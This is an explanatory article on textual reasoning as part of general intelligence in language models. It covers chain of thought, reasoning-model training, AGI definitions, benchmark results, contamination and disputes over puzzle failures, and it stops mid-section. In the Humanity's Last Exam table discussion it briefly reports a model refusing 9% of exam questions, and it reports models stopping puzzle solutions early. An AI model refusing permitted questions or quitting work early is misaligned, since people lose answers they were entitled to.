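# Textual Reasoning as a Component of General Intelligence in Language Models

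## What are textual reasoning and general intelligence?

Textual reasoning means drawing conclusions from information in text, usually by writing out the intermediate steps. A tax adviser who works through a client's papers with a notepad is doing it, and so is a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. General intelligence is broad and deep cognitive ability, meaning competence at many kinds of tasks, including new ones. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system with that ability. Language models now reason over text at or beyond expert level in many fields. Researchers disagree about how much of general intelligence this covers and what else a system would need, partly because they disagree about the evidence and what the terms mean.

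### Tokens and the context window

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Software cuts the input into tokens, and the model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes formally. The vectors pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one, with likely tokens favoured. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand rounds.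 The model's weights, the numbers used in these computations, come from training and normally stay fixed while people use the model.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing AI systems, treats direct text input as a sense that humans lack. People take in text through their eyes, or through their fingertips in braille, while a model receives it directly. Some information is lost before the text reaches the model. A model gets "strawberry" as one or more chunks rather than as ten letters, which helps explain why models became notorious for miscounting its r's.

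The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including both the input and the model's output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the training text. A fact can therefore influence the next token only if training has left some trace of it in the weights or it is in the window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as a typical window size. In March 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced windows of a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

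### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. To see why it helps, suppose a model reads a list of a hundred swaps among five cups and must say which cup ends up hiding the ball. The natural method is to follow the swaps in order, updating the ball's position after each one. But a transformer that must answer immediately has only a fixed number of layers in which to do this, and no known method lets a fixed number of layers handle lists of any length. If the model can write "after swap 1 the ball is under cup 3", it can work out the next swap from that position.

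In symbols, let $F(w)$ be the token that the model produces from text $w$. A direct answer is $F(w)$. With a chain of thought, the model builds a growing text

$$w_0 = w, \qquad w_{i+1} = w_i \cdot F(w_i),$$

where the dot means "followed by", and the answer comes at the end. The function never changes. What changes is that it gets to run many times, each time on a text that includes its earlier results. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), liken each intermediate token to a recurrent state, meaning a stored value that a computation updates as it goes.

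Writing out a chain of thought expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that without a chain, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a small class called AC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays constant however long the input grows. With $T$ written steps, and vectors that grow slowly with the input, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can. Intuitively, it can work out the gates one after another and write down each value. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a chain growing with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one growing in proportion to the input's length adds real power on sequential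 problems.

These theorems are about what some setting of the weights could compute, but training might never find that setting. So Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four problems. One was modular addition, which parallel computation handles easily, and a single layer was enough for its simplest case. The others were composing permutations (the general form of the cup problem), repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit. On those three, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while models with one succeeded with a few layers.

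Some of the benefit seems to come simply from doing more computation. As Li and colleagues point out, earlier researchers had improved models' answers just by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt, and even by showing the models worked examples that contained wrong steps. Whether the written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer is a separate question. Models can also do extra computation without writing any text, using designs covered in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025).

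### Reasoning models

At first, users got chains of thought by asking models for them. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before answering. Training starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) divides the later training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form by having the model imitate good examples. Preference tuning teaches taste, using a judge trained on people's choices. In the third kind, a program checks the result, for instance by running a unit test or comparing the answer with a known one. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this third method as dominant for reasoning models.

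The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early and unusually full account of it. For each training question, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had the model write 16 answers. A correct final answer earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers; the content of the reasoning earned nothing either way. The algorithm then scored each answer against its siblings:

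$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains the scheme as giving a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the 4 correct answers more probable and those in the 12 wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

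DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, this way, without worked examples to imitate. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when a vote over several attempts decided each answer. Its chains of reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point it began using the word "wait" much more often as it rechecked its steps. The chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, which DeepSeek corrected in the released model with further training stages.

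### Kinds of reasoning, and recall

Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences. Psychologists and logicians usually distinguish four main kinds.

Deductive reasoning draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are: "Every parcel posted before noon arrives the next day, and Ana posted hers at ten on Monday morning, so it arrives on Tuesday." Inductive reasoning draws a general conclusion from particular cases, and that conclusion is only probable: "All forty parcels we checked from that depot were damp, so most of its parcels probably are." Abductive reasoning proposes the explanation that best fits the observations: "The road is wet but the parked cars are dry, so a street-cleaning truck probably went by." Analogical reasoning applies a conclusion about one situation to a similar one: "A narrower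 pipe lets less water through, so a thinner wire probably lets less current through."

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, and this somewhat affects how models learn. A program can easily check a sum or a logic puzzle, but whether an explanation is the best one available is harder to check automatically. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks therefore trains induction, abduction and analogy mostly when a checkable task happens to need them. For example, repairing a program requires a guess about what is causing the fault.

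Reasoning also differs from recalling a known answer. Burnell and colleagues remark that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. The difference lies in how someone arrives at an answer, and the answer itself may not show it. If one student derives the formula for the sum of the first hundred whole numbers and another remembers 5,050 from a book, their exam papers can look the same. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that tests like the SAT and the bar exam cannot distinguish a model that repeats its training data from one with flexible ability.

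The DeepMind framework has a version of this problem. It is meant to measure what a system can do, regardless of how, yet its definition of reasoning excludes recall. In practice, it relies on private test questions that the system cannot have seen, which prevents the system from recalling a particular answer but not from recalling a method. That may be strict enough, since a person who applies a familiar method to a new problem is usually said to be reasoning.

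### General intelligence and the term AGI

Burnell and colleagues ask for a system that is "highly capable and highly general", which requires both depth and breadth. The two can vary separately. A chess program can beat every human alive and do nothing else, while another system might attempt every task but only at a beginner's level.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more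 like an account of the mind than it was. Gubrud was describing systems that could replace people in mines, factories, cockpits and war rooms, and added that they need not be conscious.

The term became popular through Goertzel and Shane Legg, neither of whom knew of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on powerful, broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". That title seemed too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while the DeepMind paper, which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. Goertzel and Pennachin's book included a requirement that Gubrud's definition had not spelled out, the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built.

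According to Mitchell, the name appealed to computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car, and a later "coffee test" required a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots stayed clumsy, and in Mitchell's telling, common definitions shifted towards cognitive tasks and then towards whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This shift matters for textual reasoning because far more of what people do at a computer can be put into text than of what they do in a kitchen.

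Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, but says some are more general than others. Goertzel liked the word "general" partly because it echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists, whether natural or artificial. Gopnik thinks different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

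### Part, necessary, sufficient

People who accept the idea can mean three different things by "textual reasoning matters for general intelligence," and they often switch between these meanings within an argument.

The weakest claim is that textual reasoning is part of general intelligence, meaning that a full list of the abilities involved would include it. Burnell and colleagues hold a similar view. They count reasoning as one of ten faculties and place taking in text under another, perception. An ability can be part of general intelligence without being necessary for it. For example, sight is part of human perception, but blind people are as generally intelligent as anyone else.

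A stronger claim is that textual reasoning is necessary for general intelligence. Human history counts against this, because for most of it nobody could read, yet someone who had never seen writing could still track an animal, settle a feud and learn a new trade. A defender can weaken the claim to say that reasoning is necessary and text is only one form of it. The claim can also be limited to AGI. Burnell and colleagues would require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a human reader does, which makes the skill necessary by definition.

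The strongest claim is that good enough textual reasoning is sufficient for general intelligence. Someone can accept that textual reasoning is part of general intelligence and still reject this claim. For example, the coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A model might write faultless instructions for doing so, and work out from a description of the room where the cups must be. A believer in the test can accept that this ability is a real part of intelligence and still fail the model because it hasn't made any coffee. Someone might also reject the claim because a system can reason well but retain nothing. If a clerk reasoned perfectly about any file on the desk but forgot every case at the end of the day, an employer could admire the reasoning and still conclude that the clerk would never learn the job.

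One can also accept sufficiency and reject necessity, by treating text as one of several ways to reach general intelligence. Sufficiency can mean two things. It can mean that skill at textual reasoning is general intelligence, in which case people who believe in the coffee test have the wrong concept. Or it can mean that enough of that skill would bring the remaining abilities with it, for example because the system could write software to steer a robot or keep notes that serve as a memory. The second claim is a prediction, and experiments can count against it, but the results will be clear only if everyone agrees whether the test is of the model alone or of the model with its tools and notes. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, but they acknowledge that this is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent on being handed a calculator.

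## How is reasoning over text tested, and how well do models do?

Researchers test textual reasoning mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most contain a few hundred to several thousand questions with answers short enough for software to check. The best models of late 2026 get nearly everything right on several well-known benchmarks, including one where a leading model scored below 10% at the start of the year. These scores are weaker evidence of reasoning if the models could have produced the right answers some other way.

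### One question, step by step

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrates deduction with a puzzle about four people. David knows Jack, who is a friend of Mr. Zhang. Jack knows Ms. Lin, who is a friend of David. Anyone in the group who knows Jack has a master's degree, and anyone who knows Ms. Lin comes from Shanghai. The task is to work out who has a master's degree and comes from Shanghai.

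David knows Jack, so David has a master's degree. David is also a friend of Ms. Lin, so he knows her and comes from Shanghai. David is therefore the answer, and checking the other options confirms it. Jack knows Ms. Lin, so he must come from Shanghai, but we can't infer that he has a master's degree. Mr. Zhang is Jack's friend, so he has a master's degree, but he may not know Ms. Lin. Ms. Lin might know Jack, but we can't infer that she comes from Shanghai.

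Even this puzzle requires the solver to assume, without being told, that friends know each other and that nobody counts as knowing themselves. Without the second assumption, Jack knows himself, so he has a master's degree and is another correct answer. Most people make both assumptions without noticing. A model that got the puzzle wrong might have reasoned correctly from an unusual reading of "knows".

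A right answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have guessed or recalled it. The puzzle has four options, so a guesser is right one time in four. One right answer therefore favours "this model can solve such puzzles" over "this model is guessing" by 4 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. Enough questions will rule out guessing but not recall, because this puzzle has been public since 2020 and the model may have seen it in training. To test for recall, a scorer can change the relationships so that the answer becomes Mr. Zhang and see whether the model still picks David. Researchers have run many such altered tests and disagree about what the failures mean.

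### Logic puzzles and mixed sets

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) built the *LogiQA* benchmark from China's national civil service examination. They started with 13,918 questions and removed duplicates and any that needed a picture or table. Translators then put the remaining 8,678 into English. The passages supply most of the necessary facts, so the questions test deduction more than knowledge. In one, Hank promises to go climbing tomorrow if it doesn't rain. It drizzles, Hank goes anyway, and Jimmy accuses him of breaking the promise. The correct option is that Jimmy's reasoning is illogical, since Hank never said what would happen if it did rain.

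Three postgraduate students averaged 86% on a sample of 500 questions from LogiQA. The best model of 2020 scored 35%, and guessing would score 25%. Models have since closed that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues use 86% on LogiQA 2.0, an enlarged version, as their pass mark for deduction. They gave no credit to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and full credit to GPT-5, from 2025.

Other logic datasets test other skills. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes AR-LSAT, which takes ordering and grouping puzzles from the American law-school entrance test, and CLUTRR, which tests whether a model can read a short story and infer how two family members are related. FOLIO pairs English passages with translations into formal logic, so software can check whether a conclusion is true, false or undetermined.

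ZebraLogic tests reasoning with "who owns the zebra?" puzzles, which require almost no outside knowledge. Clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the red house" determine who lives in each house and what they have. A puzzle with $n$ houses and $m$ attributes has $(n!)^m$ possible arrangements, or about 25 billion for five houses and five attributes. Software can generate endless new puzzles of any size, so memorised answers are little use. However, the test is narrow, since few real problems state all their rules and have exactly one solution.

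Some benchmarks mix many kinds of task to test breadth. BIG-Bench Hard, from 2022, collected 23 tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average human rater, such as tracking shuffled objects, working out dates and spotting sarcasm. Models soon mastered it, and in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind replaced each task with a harder one that called for similar skills to make BIG-Bench Extra Hard. An average over such different tasks is a fair summary of a model's range, but it doesn't show which kinds of reasoning the model failed at.

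### Mathematics and science

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys 6 bags of 9 blue pens and 2 bags of 6 red ones, so she has $22 + 10 + 54 + 12 = 98$ pens. The arithmetic is easy, and the problems test whether a model can turn a story into the right sum. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a score above 95%, subject to checks for memorisation.

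FrontierMath, at the other extreme, is a set of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. It has four tiers, with research-level problems in Tier 4. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that is hard to guess and that software can check. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still scoring below 10% on Tier 4, while its successor Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 97.6% for that model.

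Within a year, models went from solving almost none of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier of one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, to solving nearly all of them. Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so a difference of two or three percentage points between models can be a single problem. The scoring checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a number it reached through a conjecture it never proved, which a mathematician would consider incomplete.

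GPQA does something similar for biology, physics and chemistry, with multiple-choice questions meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, also tests models on the hardest 198 of these questions, called GPQA Diamond. It reports accuracies of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could use the web. The six models in OpenAI's comparison all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. These scores are far above the experts' but too close together to be much help in ranking the leading models.

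### Long documents

To reason over a long text, a model must also find the relevant parts. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one. OpenAI reports scores of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight such requests.

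That is impressive, but it mostly takes search and bookkeeping. A lawyer who can find every clause in a contract may still misjudge how two of them interact. Artificial Analysis has a separate test in which models must combine and reason about information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar benchmark, LongBench v2, with a pass mark of 55%. They also require a model to recognise when a document doesn't settle the question, and to make things up less than 1% of the time on a further test.

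### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, which had until then been a standard exam across academic subjects. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors describe a much harder exam that they created in response, named Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because it was meant to be the last of its kind. The Center for AI Safety is a research non-profit, and Scale AI supplies training data to AI companies.

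The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Each question needed one short, indisputable answer that a quick web search wouldn't find. One contributor asked how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gave a verse from a Hebrew psalm and asked for its closed syllables, based on recent research on medieval pronunciation.

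Before any human reviewer saw a question, several leading models tried it. If they got it right, the organisers rejected it. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, which left about 6,000 candidates. After a further round of approval, the organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a separate set private. Mathematics makes up 41% of the published exam. About 14% of the questions need an image as well as text, so the full score doesn't measure textual reasoning alone. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 text-only questions.

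Scores at launch were tiny. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, and o1, an early reasoning model, 8.0%. The models also had little idea how badly they were doing. The testers had each model state its confidence in every answer, grouped answers with similar confidence, and calculated

$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(a_b - c_b)^2},$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $b$, $a_b$ is the share of those that are correct, and $c_b$ is the average stated confidence. A model that claimed 90% confidence throughout and got 8% right would have an error of 82 points. The error for o1 was 83. GPT-5 later brought it down to 50, which is still poor.

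Accuracy has risen quickly since then, as the table shows. The top score was 38.3% in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026), and by August the best text-only score was above 55%.

| Model | Score | Questions and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Full exam, at launch | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| o1 | 8.0% | Full exam, at launch | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
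| GPT-5 | 25.3% | Full exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% | Leaderboard, January 2026 | University of Sydney |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Text-only questions | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | With tools | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | With tools | OpenAI |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Tools such as web search and code can raise a score by several points, and safety rules can lower it. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions in one run and still came first, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Its score on GPQA Diamond drops from 93% to 56% if refusals count as failures. Artificial Analysis avoids most of the effect of refusals by having an older model, Opus 4.8, answer when Fable 5 declines. This gives a more sensible score, but one that combines answers from two models.

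When the exam's makers grouped the answers of 2025 models by the length of their reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with each doubling up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. They conclude that a larger reasoning budget isn't always best. That may be right, but models also tend to write the most on questions they can't solve, which would produce the same curve even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

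### Contamination

Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. It can be accidental, because developers train on vast amounts of web text, which includes online discussions of benchmarks. It can also be deliberate. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material very similar to the test. Either way, the model's score rises without a matching gain on new questions.

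HLE's private set is meant to detect this. If a model gets 60% on the published questions and 45% on private ones of equal difficulty, about 15 points of the published score probably come from exposure. HLE's makers also list models released after the exam separately, since their developers could have seen the questions. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath unpublished for the same reason. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding problems from recent contests, so testers can use ones that appeared after a model's training ended. These safeguards can still fail, because a company that runs a private test on its own model usually has to see the questions, and a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

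A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. When Anthropic ran HLE on its Claude Mythos Preview model, it blocked known sources that discuss the exam, according to an online summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. A second model read every transcript for signs of copied answers, and confirmed cases counted as wrong.

### Knowledge mixed with inference

The hummingbird question is hard mainly because few people know the relevant anatomy. Reasoning ability can't replace that knowledge, and even a mediocre reasoner might answer correctly with the right monograph. Many HLE questions do need long derivations, especially in mathematics, but the total score doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge. OpenAI's own comparison suggests that this mixture affects how models rank. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by about ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but trails it by about eight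 on HLE, which would be odd if both tests measured the same skill.

One way to separate reasoning from knowledge is to put all the necessary facts in the question, as LogiQA mostly does and ZebraLogic does completely. Another is to run the same exam with and without reference material. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with tools, which included web search and code execution. If missing facts were the main obstacle, web search should have helped more. The comparison is rough, though, because code execution also helps with calculation, and some facts in HLE are hard to find even with search.

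It may be impossible to separate knowledge and inference completely. A mathematician who recognises that a problem can be solved with a certain theorem is using both. Tests that exclude knowledge measure inference more directly, but they resemble expert work less.

### Selection against particular models

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised HLE, acknowledge that its launch scores were low partly because they had thrown out questions that models could answer. Suppose a teacher makes a quiz entirely of questions that Alice got wrong last week. Alice will score close to zero, while Beth, who is equally good but has different gaps, might get a third of them right. Anyone who saw only these results would think Beth was much better.

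Similarly, a new model can beat the models used to filter the questions without being better overall. The exam's makers therefore warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero. They also chose not to filter repeatedly, so the exam retains some questions that models sometimes get right by luck. Comparisons are most reliable between models released after the exam. GPT-5, which scored 25%, and Fable 5, which scored 55%, were both released after it, so filtering can't explain much of the difference between them.

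Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong. If 40 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve four-fifths of the other 960, only 192 sound questions remain. Nearly all 40 flawed ones remain too, because a model that gives the true answer to a flawed question is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong official answers rises from 4% to about 17%, and human reviewers have to find them among questions chosen for being obscure.

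In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, in one of several outside audits that *HLE-Verified* (2026) cites. Those subjects, counting medicine with biology, make up 18% of the exam, so errors at that rate would affect about 5% of all questions. A perfect model would then score about 95%, or less if other subjects have errors too. *HLE-Verified* corrects what it can, sets disputed questions apart, and measures how much the flaws distort accuracy and calibration. The best models still score far below 95%, so wrong answer keys don't explain most of their misses, but they will matter more as scores rise.

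### Problems without an answer key

In January 2026, the University of Sydney objected that developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards, which is like cramming for an exam. This is a fair worry about any benchmark score, but it applies much less to unsolved problems, because they have no known answers to leak.

OpenAI published two such results with GPT-6 Astra, both about the gaps between prime numbers. Primes thin out as numbers get larger, but mathematicians believe that pairs only 2 apart, such as 29 and 31, never run out. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped prove a bound of 186. In the other result, Astra improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had not changed in more than 80 years. OpenAI released the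 proofs with shortened versions of the model's chain of thought.

Astra had surely learned much of the earlier work on primes, as has any number theorist who attempts the problem. It could have recalled the methods from that work, but it had to work out the new bound, which wasn't in the literature. This is much better evidence of reasoning than a two-point gain on an exam. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a list of solved problems, unlike a benchmark, leaves out failed attempts.

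Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newer model solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that software can check line by line, so every step must be spelled out, including those a human reader might accept as obvious. This was not a new discovery, but it required an extremely long chain of deductions without a single invalid step.

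## Do failures on easy or altered problems show that models are not reasoning?

Language models that prove new theorems can still miscount the mugs in a picture, or get a school problem wrong because it includes an irrelevant detail. Critics have taken such failures to show that models only match patterns from their training data. That was plausible for many models from 2024. At least on text, the best models of late 2026 make errors that look more like lapses, because they usually get closely related questions right.

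### The argument from altered problems

A pupil who can work out that 3 boxes of 12 eggs contain 36 eggs should also be able to work out how many pencils are in 4 boxes of 15, even if two of the boxes are blue. If a model's success depends on a problem's names, numbers or irrelevant details rather than just its logical structure, the argument goes, the model isn't reasoning.

Failures on easy or altered problems don't by themselves show that a model can't reason. People also make mistakes in arithmetic they understand, especially when the numbers are awkward, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. The argument has to distinguish capability, which is what a system can do under good conditions, from reliability, which is how consistently it does it. A system that lacks a capability should fail on most problems that require it, however often it tries, while an unreliable system should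 have scattered failures that a second attempt or more careful work often fixes. One wrong answer could have either cause, so distinguishing them requires looking at how the failures are distributed.

### School problems with new details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled in the blanks in 50 different ways and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the altered versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One likely explanation is contamination of the training data, since the original questions had been public for years. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

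Scores also varied between versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could produce most of this variation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues treat as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 100}$, or 3.6 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 16 points apart, even if changing the names and numbers made no difference.

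The researchers then made the problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A further price cut after 25 minutes brings this down to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause. This drop is weak evidence that models are not reasoning, because any solver has more chances to make a mistake on a longer problem.

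Irrelevant clauses are a better test because they add no steps to the solution. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$ kiwis. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model tested, with a drop of more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and a significant drop for o1-preview. Most models did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers.

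These drops are far too large to be due to chance. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so it is usually sensible to assume that every number matters. But a solver who thought about the question would have counted the small kiwis, because their size doesn't affect the total. The study didn't include schoolchildren, so it doesn't show how many of them would also have subtracted five. Most of the models were also small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and we can infer little from the results about the much stronger models that followed.

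### Puzzles that can grow

A puzzle can also become larger while its rules stay the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four such puzzles, with software checking each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters in a row must swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible.

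The Tower of Hanoi grows fastest. To move $n$ disks, the solver must move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the other $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so } M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

The team, most of them at Apple, gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. More surprisingly, their accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt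 contained the full algorithm and they only had to carry it out.

The number of moves also did not predict the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing, typically by the fifth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would suggest that the model relied on recall. However, River Crossing also requires a search through combinations of passengers, whereas a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi.

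### The dispute over the collapse

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. It points out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, yet the scoring counted them as failures. The Apple team accepted that these cases were unsuitable and removed them, but kept their conclusion because most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

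Lawsen also argues that models ran out of tokens or stopped early to avoid running out. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped deliberately, and one output included the line "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In response, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But neither explanation can account for the failures at eight disks. The full solution takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models failed by making an illegal move, the first at around move 40.

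When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown that they understand calculus. That is fair, but writing out a thousand moves isn't a good test of understanding either, because a person who knew how the puzzle works could still lose their place.

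### Sharp collapses and small slips

A sudden collapse in accuracy can come from small slips as well as from a lack of understanding. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so a solver that gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, has a $p^{2^n-1}$ chance of a perfect solution.

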